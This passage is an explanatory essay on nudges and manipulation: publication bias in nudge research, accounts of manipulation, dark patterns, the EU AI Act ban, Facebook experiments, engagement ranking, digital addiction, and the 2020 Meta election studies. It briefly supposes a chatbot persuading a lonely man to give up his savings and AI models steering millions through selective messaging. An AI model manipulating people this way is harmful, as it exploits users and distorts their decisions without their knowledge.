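A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. An employer can enrol all new staff in a pension unless they opt out, or enrol only those who sign up. Staff who do nothing get a pension only under the first policy.

Switching away from a default takes effort, even if only a few minutes' worth, and people put it off. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) classes defaults as nudges that work through effort. Some people also see the default as a recommendation, or come to see it as something they already have and would lose by switching.

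Defaults have the most effect on people who have no strong preference. An employee who needs all her wages this month will fill in the form to opt out of a default deduction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that people respond more to a nudge when it favours something they already wanted, and that telling them about the nudge does not weaken it. So a default can change what many indifferent people do, but it is a poor way to make someone act against a firm wish.

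### How large the effects are

Early successes made nudges popular with governments, and hundreds of organisations worldwide adopted them. Later trials gave inconsistent results and smaller effects at scale than expected, according to *Scaling Nudges* (2025).

In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled the published nudging experiments and found an average standardised effect of 0.43, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 67th percentile. They detected publication bias but judged it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and called the bias severe.

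Their correction combines two kinds of statistical model. One kind estimates how much more likely a study is to be published if its result is statistically significant. The other tests whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they will if small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The method gives most weight to the models that fit the data best. The table shows the standardised effects, with 95 per cent intervals where the corrected estimate is clearly above zero.

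| Type of nudge | Before correction | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise estimate per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is stronger than its results. For all nudges together, the evidence was inconclusive, because the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. When only the most precise estimates were used, the data were about three times as likely if an effect exists as if it doesn't. The evidence against an effect was strong only for nudges that provide information, and fairly strong for those that offer assistance. A useful effect remains quite possible for nudges that change how choices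 are structured, such as defaults.

The correction could also be wrong. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) warns that false assumptions about publication bias lead to false estimates, and that studies of nudges differ so much that their average is hard to interpret. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputes Mertens and colleagues' interpretation of their data. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied between studies in every field except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is small.

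A better test includes trials whether or not they were published. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, covering 23 million people. Nudges in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

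DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. If 26 per cent of people would act without a nudge, roughly the average in the journal trials, a trial with 200 people in each group must find a difference of about 8.6 points to reach statistical significance. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would need a lot of luck to reach that threshold, and the published estimate would then be at least six times the true effect. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the remaining gap.

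Even with complete records, a unit could choose to report the most flattering outcome from a trial. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* points out that DellaVigna and Linos assumed the units had not reported their results selectively.

The units' average effect of 1.4 percentage points is an 8 per cent increase, which implies that about 17.5 per cent of people acted without the nudge. With that baseline, 1.4 points is a standardised effect of about 0.04, the same as the corrected average for all nudges in the table. The match is partly luck, because the two collections contain different nudges, but both suggest that the average nudge has a small effect. Such a nudge may still be worth using. If a redesigned letter goes to a million people and costs no more than the old one, a 1.4-point effect means 14,000 more people claim a benefit or get a vaccination.

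### Accounts of manipulation

Whether a nudge is manipulative is a separate question from how well it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting look like manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to find one definition that covers them all.

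*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to a person's judgement. A coercer leaves the person only one acceptable option, but the person knows what is happening. A manipulator deliberately steers a person's decision in a way that the person does not notice and could not easily notice. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a moment of distress, and manipulation is more worrying the more closely it is tailored to one person's weaknesses.

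The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), instead defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. The target may adopt a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or give too much attention to something unimportant. Noggle also counts pressure that leads people to act against their better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop a teenager nagging.

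The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Susser and colleagues imagine a man who loves martinis but should not drink. His friends parade martinis in front of him until he has one. They have hidden nothing, so on the hidden-influence account they have not manipulated him. On Noggle's account they have, if he drinks against his better judgement. Other friends secretly arrange for him to see accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and he decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, because his friends redirected his decision without his knowledge. On Noggle's account it is not manipulation, because the man has made no mistake, unless the articles made him worry too much about calories.

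Each account has a weak point. Nagging and guilt trips are obvious, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that people who give in to open pressure were either coerced or moved by bad reasons. Noggle has to explain all manipulative pressure as weakness of will, and the Encyclopedia describes it as an open question whether that will convince other philosophers.

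### A default, a flatterer and a selective truth

An employer who automatically enrols staff in a pension, and tells them about it and how to leave, influences them openly. An online shop hides its influence when it adds insurance to every basket and relies on customers to miss the small box that removes it. Defining manipulation as hidden influence gives the same answer in these cases as defining it as causing a mistake, since a customer who buys unwanted insurance without noticing has made a mistake, while an employee who had always meant to save has not.

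Defenders of nudges often say that deliberately setting a default cannot be manipulation, because someone has to set one. The Encyclopedia responds that passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

Flattery is a less clear case. A salesman tells a customer that a coat looks wonderful on her. If he is lying and she believes him, he has manipulated her on either account. But she may see through him and buy the coat because she enjoys the attention. Susser and colleagues would then say that she made her own decision for a bad reason, while Noggle would ask whether she bought it against her better judgement. If the compliment is true, neither account gives much reason to object. Customers can be expected to know that the salesman wants his commission.

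A true but selective message depends even more on what people know about the sender. Minnesota told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping that the rest would pay too. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative because, although the figure was true, the state may have hidden its purpose. A voter who watches an attack advertisement knows that a rival chose the facts, and so has reason to be suspicious. The voter would lack that reason if the same facts came from an apparently neutral adviser. On Noggle's account, the adviser's message would be manipulative if it led the voter to give some minor failing too much weight, even though every sentence was accurate.

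Companies have used several of these techniques on individuals. Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues consider this clearly manipulative because it misled drivers about what they would earn. Uber also told drivers who were about to stop that they were $10 short of a round total. Susser and colleagues do not object to these messages in the same way, because drivers could see what Uber was doing. They would worry that Uber was manipulating drivers, however, if it secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

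None of this shows that a technique works. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning it has happened only if it affected the person's decision. They therefore judge a company's practices by whether a reasonable person would expect those practices to manipulate people. By that standard, the practices Cambridge Analytica said it used were manipulative even if they changed no votes.

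A program that tries many page designs and keeps whichever sells most may end up with one that exploits its users, although nobody chose it for that reason. Susser and colleagues require intent for manipulation, so they would have to look for it in the people who built or used the program. The Encyclopedia describes an alternative from Michael Klenk, who counts influence as manipulative when the influencer does not care whether it gives people good reasons to act.

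### Deceptive interfaces

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested interfaces of a kind whose designers knowingly confuse users or make it hard for them to do what they want. They offered American adults a dubious identity-protection service and led them to believe that accepting would really sign them up. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. A second saw a mildly manipulative design that recommended accepting and required extra steps to decline. A third saw an aggressive version, in which they also had to go through more screens and answer a confusingly worded question.

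About 11 per cent of people accepted the plain offer, compared with 26 per cent when the design was mildly manipulative and 42 per cent when it was aggressively so. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked especially well in a second experiment. The price of the service had little effect on acceptance when the design was manipulative.

An effect of 15 to 31 points is far larger than the average nudge produces, partly because the designs interfered directly with the choice. Someone who misread a trick question might accept an offer without wanting it. The experiment also measured only a single click, and a person who later notices the charge can cancel. Still, 58 per cent of people refused even the aggressive version, so the designer could not count on any particular customer accepting.

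### The legal definition in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 5*, which has applied since February 2025, defines the harmful manipulation it bans. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

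The distortion can be the objective or the effect of the technique, so a company need not have intended it. The law is much narrower than the philosophers' definitions in another way, because it requires significant harm. The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention important adverse effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests. The law would not apply to the friends who secretly discouraged a man from drinking, even if they had used an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines also do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

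This definition fits a chatbot that persuades a lonely man to hand over his savings better than one that makes millions of voters slightly more likely to choose a candidate. In the second case, no single voter suffers much, and most would have voted the same way anyway.

### The Facebook turnout experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) shows how such small effects add up. On the day of the November 2010 congressional elections, nearly all American adults who opened Facebook saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to find their polling place, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 1 per cent saw the message without the pictures, and another 1 per cent saw no message.

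The researchers then checked public voting records for about 6 million users. Turnout was a fraction of a percentage point higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the full message brought out about 60,000 voters directly, or one for every thousand people who saw it. They attribute another 280,000 votes to its effect on recipients' close friends, for a total of about 340,000.

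The larger figure is less certain because it depends on working out which friends are close enough to influence each other. But Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, and Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, again found a significant increase in voting. They had expected a smaller effect because so many other organisations urge people to vote in a presidential year.

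### Half a point across 100 million people

Suppose a message reaches 100 million people and raises the share who choose an option by 0.5 percentage points. That is a net change of 500,000 decisions (0.005 × 100,000,000), but nobody can say whose decisions changed.

The sender may still be able to predict very accurately how many people will change their decision. If each of 100 million recipients independently has a one in 200 chance of doing so, the total will almost always fall within 2,000 of 500,000. But if the sender predicted that a particular recipient would change her decision, that prediction would be wrong 199 times in 200.

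In practice, the sender's main difficulty is distinguishing an effect of half a percentage point from zero. If about half of people would choose the option anyway, this takes a trial with roughly 360,000 people. A large platform can run one in an afternoon. A regulator, journalist or rival without a control group may never detect the effect.

### Control over a chosen person

This sender differs from someone who can determine what one chosen person does but has no influence over anyone else. Such a person could not change the result of a national election unless it came down to a single vote, but could make a bank employee approve a fraudulent transfer, a guard open a door or an official hand over a secret document. He could also ruin the life of someone he dislikes.

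The sender with a half-point effect cannot do any of these things reliably, but she can tilt a close referendum, sell half a million more packets of cigarettes or lower a country's vaccination rate. Her victims may never know she affected them, and a court would struggle to find anyone who could prove it.

Some crimes need only one victim, who can be anyone. If a fraudulent message has a one in 200 chance of working on each recipient, and recipients respond independently, the chance that it works on at least one of 1,000 people is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99 per cent. A weak influence is therefore enough to get into a large company through whichever employee falls for it. It is not enough to deceive a specific employee, such as the only one with the key to the vault, unless the attacker can keep trying.

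### When small effects add up

Small effects matter most when they come from one source and push in one direction. If 100 sources each shift opinion by half a point in the same direction, the shifts add up to 50 points. If each pushes in a random direction, the typical total is only about 5 points, because it grows with the square root of the number of sources. Real effects would not simply add up, because people who have heard an argument 50 times have little reason to respond to it again. Organised opponents can offset each other more fully than sources pushing at random, as rival campaigns do when they match each other's spending.

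Facebook's turnout message came from a single source but favoured neither party. If 52 per cent of the 340,000 extra voters supported one party and 48 per cent the other, the first party's net gain would be 13,600 votes, or about 31 in each of the 435 congressional districts. If Facebook had shown the message only to one party's supporters, and all 340,000 extra votes had gone to that party, the gain would have been about 780 votes per district.

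Users would have had trouble noticing, since they don't normally see one another's screens. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* tests this kind of selective messaging in simulated feeds. It also has two screenshots of Google's home page from 27 October 2020, one with a reminder to vote and one without. The screenshots show that users could get different pages on the same day, but not that Google chose who saw the reminder by their politics. A few companies whose AI models advise millions of people would also be shared sources of this kind.

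In an election, the margin matters as much as the size of the effect. A switch by half a per cent of voters would have reversed the result of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the official margin was 537 votes out of almost 6 million. In a contest that one side wins by 10 points, the same switch would not change the winner. Sales and vaccinations have no such threshold, so each extra one counts whatever other people do.

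People may also do more of one thing by doing less of another. *Scaling Nudges* examines this problem, known as substitution. If a reminder gets people to put £10 million into a savings scheme, but they take £9 million of it out of other accounts, they have saved only £1 million more. A trial that measured only the money put into the scheme would report ten times the true gain.

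## Engagement ranking and time spent

A social media feed is also choice architecture, but a computer rearranges it for each user every time they open the app. A platform usually has far more posts than anyone will read, so their order largely determines what people see.

### How a feed is ranked

For each post it could show, the system predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. It multiplies each probability (*p*) by a weight (*w*) that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

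score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) used ten such predictions, including whether the user would linger on a post for at least two minutes.

Suppose a user could see either a friend's wedding photograph or a stranger's angry post about a new tax. The weights and probabilities in the table are invented.

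| Action | Weight | Chance, photograph | Chance, angry post | Score, photograph | Score, angry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 15 | 1% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Linger for two minutes | 5 | 3% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The angry post ranks first because this company gives replies a high weight, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. The user can therefore see more arguments without anyone at the company deciding that they should. If the company cut the weight on replies from 15 to 2, the photograph would rank first, with a score of 0.37 to the angry post's 0.33.

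Companies tune these systems with continual A/B tests. They try a change, such as a new weight, on a random sample of users and keep it if those users stay longer or come back more often. Because platforms record every minute of use, companies can find very small improvements and accumulate them over years. Advertisers and campaigns rarely get such good feedback on sales or votes. Use of the platform is the behaviour these companies can most easily learn to increase. Whether they could also learn to change what users want is a separate question.

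### How much ranking changes use

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly picked posts. Over a month, they spent 35 per cent less time on the platform than the control group and viewed 14 per cent fewer posts.

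A later survey found no detectable difference between their political attitudes and the control group's, but it could detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. Most of the campaign effects described earlier are smaller than that, so the survey does not rule out political influence from the feed. Still, the same change affected use far more visibly than opinion.

A random feed is an extreme comparison. People may use it less simply because it ignores their preferences, so a drop in use would not show that engagement ranking had controlled them. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is a fairer comparison. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

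Users also kept their tastes. People with random feeds viewed 27 per cent fewer toxic (rude or abusive) posts but shared only 20 per cent fewer. Those who had previously viewed the most toxic posts cut their use of the platform the most, and reported spending more time on other apps.

### Habit and self-control

People may also use a platform more than they think they should. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this excess. They define digital addiction as both habit formation, in which using a platform today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

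To test whether use was habit-forming, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, they separately gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits, most of which users could not immediately override. Nobody had to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that constrained them and kept those limits until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone content with her own habits would have no reason to do.

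Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and attributed 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The experiment measured 22 of those minutes directly. The rest depends on assumptions about how habits form, although most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimated that the excess varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

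The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos became so popular. The experiment did not change the feeds, and it included web browsers, which have no feed of their own. The results therefore show that people struggle to limit their use of these apps, but not how much of the struggle comes from ranking and how much from having friends, news and entertainment always within reach.

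In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The participants spent more time with friends and family and watching television, and kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25 to 40 per cent of the benefit of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. The payments to reduce use had the same average effect.

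### Hiding toxic posts

If engagement ranking favours posts that people react to, removing the most provocative ones should reduce use. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 742 participants installed a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared.

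Time on Facebook fell by 9.2 per cent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there. But they spent 1.8 minutes a day more on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so they may not have gained any free time. What they wrote on Facebook and Twitter also became 25 to 30 per cent less toxic, even though the extension never hid their own posts.

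Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found no such effect in two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. The second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent, but people visited just as often and posted just as much, including just as much offensive material. It could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, well below the 0.054 drop in overall engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found.

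The two platforms probably had different amounts of toxic content to hide. Nextdoor hid posts that scored at least 0.7 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while the browser extension used a threshold of 0.3 on a similar scale and so also removed much milder posts. Nextdoor's users also post under their real names to people who live nearby. Toxic posts may therefore hold people's attention only on platforms where such posts are common.

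### Engagement and what users say they want

People may click on a post without being glad they saw it. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, which suggests they clicked out of curiosity about something they disliked. They did not ask for more money to read posts that merely contained swearing.

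Milli and colleagues compared engagement on Twitter with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts in each of 806 users' engagement-ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. Each user then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

The engagement-ranked posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users said they preferred the engagement-ranked posts only slightly overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they preferred the chronological feed's political posts, by 0.18.

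The researchers also re-ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. The new feed contained less anger, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. The test had only about 20 posts per person to rank, so it could not show what a platform would achieve by ranking millions this way. A different approach may avoid the new feed's problems. Northwestern University (2026) describes a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. People saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform.

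### The emotional contagion experiment

Ranking might also change how people feel. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. For some users it left out a share of their friends' posts containing positive words, and for others a share of those containing negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports how often such words appeared in the users' own posts.

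People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand written, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 51st percentile. Even this may overstate the effect on feelings, since people can match their friends' tone without sharing their mood.

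The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent, and the researchers relied instead on the data policy that everyone accepts on joining. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that the project did not need review by its ethics board because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal, *PNAS*, later published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but said the study may not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out.

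Defenders of the experiment pointed out that Facebook alters its feed all the time, and that condemning the one test it published would encourage secrecy about the rest. That concern is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. The tiny effect does not answer it either, because the researchers could not have known its size beforehand, and an average is little guide to how the test affected users who were already depressed.

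### The case that heavy use reflects preference

Heavy use may simply mean that people like these products. In Kalra's experiment, people left when the personalised feed disappeared, which suggests that they valued it. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 per cent felt that their phones made their lives worse. Even by the estimate that poor self-control causes 31 per cent of social media use, more than two thirds of that use has other causes.

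Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while other estimates put the value users get from a single platform at $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Allcott and colleagues also note that a habit is not harmful in itself, since people can form one by learning to enjoy something.

Users may benefit from posts that look bad for them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 664 participants. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and people felt lonelier. Hiding a similar share of other posts had no such effect. The researchers argue that toxic posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what their circle is talking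 about. But it would be surprising if hiding toxic posts harmed people more than quitting Facebook helps them, so the result needs repeating.

The argument from preference is weaker for the last hour of daily use than for the first. People gave up 39 per cent of their use for about $2.30 a day, so that use can't have been worth much to them. Those who deactivated Facebook in 2018 also valued it less afterwards. Some people may stay only because everyone else does. Allcott and colleagues cite Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it for fear of missing out.

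The brief proposes distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether people would keep them if they chose in advance. Both kinds increase time spent, so a platform's usual tests cannot tell them apart. Current evidence suggests that people want most of the time they spend on social media, but a minority spend over an hour a day more than they want to.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

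On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said the platforms had hooked her as a child. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reports that the jury found the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew of the danger and were at fault for not warning users. The trial was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases, and Snap and TikTok had settled before it began.

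The jury awarded $6 million in total and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm (Los Angeles Times, *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable for $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict, but that case was about protecting children from sexual predators.

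A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. In California, a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if other causes contributed. Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, so the jurors had to infer it from evidence about her life and the companies' conduct. Their verdict concerns one person and doesn't measure how many others such designs harm, or how badly.

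The small average effects in experiments do not refute K.G.M.'s claim either. An average improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after a month without Facebook is compatible with severe harm to a few people. Those experiments also studied adults for a few weeks, whereas K.G.M. began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). An app can be one of several causes of a harm, so her claim is also compatible with Meta's response that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

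The verdict does not show which feature harmed the plaintiff. Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters as well as recommendation algorithms, and she had used them all together for years. To separate their effects, researchers would need experiments that change one feature at a time, which the platforms are best placed to run.

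## Feed algorithms and political views

Ranking changes how long people use a platform, but many critics worry more about its effect on users' politics. They suspect that ranked feeds make people angrier at the other party, or keep them in an "echo chamber" with people who already agree with them. Researchers usually test for this anger by measuring affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

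Outsiders have trouble testing these suspicions because the company controls the feed. In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the American presidential election, including the one that removed political advertisements. Meta's researchers took part, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication.

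### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Three of the experiments changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for about three months, from late September to December 2020.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change.

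A second experiment, reported in Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. They then saw much less political news, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent, according to Scimex, a science news service. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Again, their opinions did not detectably change.

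The third experiment tested the idea of the echo chamber directly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common like-minded sources were, using Facebook's own estimates of the political leaning of each user, page and group. The median American user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from sources on their own side, 14.7 per cent from the other side, and the rest from sources that leaned neither way. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side.

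The researchers then moved like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. The share of posts these users saw from such sources fell to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Posts from the other side accounted for only part of the difference, rising from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent. Users spent about as long on Facebook as before and were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

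None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed by a statistically significant amount. These measures included affective polarisation, extremity of views, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also checked 272 results for subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

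One likely reason is that politics takes up little of the feed, only 6.9 per cent of posts for the median user. People in the control group saw about 267 posts a day, so at that rate about 18 would have been political, and about ten of those would have come from like-minded sources. Cutting like-minded sources by a third would have removed only three or four political posts a day. The participants saw more politics than most users, so the true number was probably somewhat higher. But they also heard about the election from television, friends and everything else they read.

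### Leaving the platform before the election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested a larger change, removing the whole platform, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform, and paid a random 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five more weeks off the platform.

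People who left Facebook filled about a quarter of the time they had spent on it with other apps, mostly other social media. They did not get more political information elsewhere. They scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on a test of recent news, though they may also have believed slightly less of the misinformation then circulating. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people knew less about the news without Facebook.

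Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. It had no significant effect on turnout, polarisation, trust in the election or opinions of the candidates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

The result for votes is less clear. Leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample by an estimated 1.16 points, which implies that using Facebook had helped him. The estimate would have been statistically significant on its own, but it narrowly missed the stricter threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance because they were testing many outcomes. An effect of that size would matter in a close election, but the true effect could plausibly be zero.

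### Meta's emergency measures

The test of the chronological feed was flawed because the control group's feed changed partway through, which the published study did not mention. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* describes them as attempts to slow the spread of viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more strictly.

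*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a different set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. From 3 November, the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent, and it stayed lower until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that people saw 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

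A rough calculation suggests that, without the measures, the ranked feed would probably have had between 22 and 41 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The lower figure assumes that the measures cut such content by 24 per cent throughout the study (1 − 0.591/0.76), but they covered only a little over half of it. The estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

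Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that it had been open about the measures, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the independent observer appointed by the project, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The study had contained the caveat that a different ranking system might have given different results.

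The objection is strongest against the finding on misinformation, and it is harder to judge how much it affects the finding on political attitudes. The measures increased the difference in how much untrustworthy content the two groups saw, yet their attitudes still did not differ, which makes it less likely that this content was changing many minds. But the measures may also have removed inflammatory posts that would normally have polarised people with the ranked feed. In that case, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was much less inflammatory than usual.

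The academics had no way to prevent this. They had registered their plans in advance, but a platform doesn't have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows researchers are studying its feed could improve the feed during the study and change it back later.

### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

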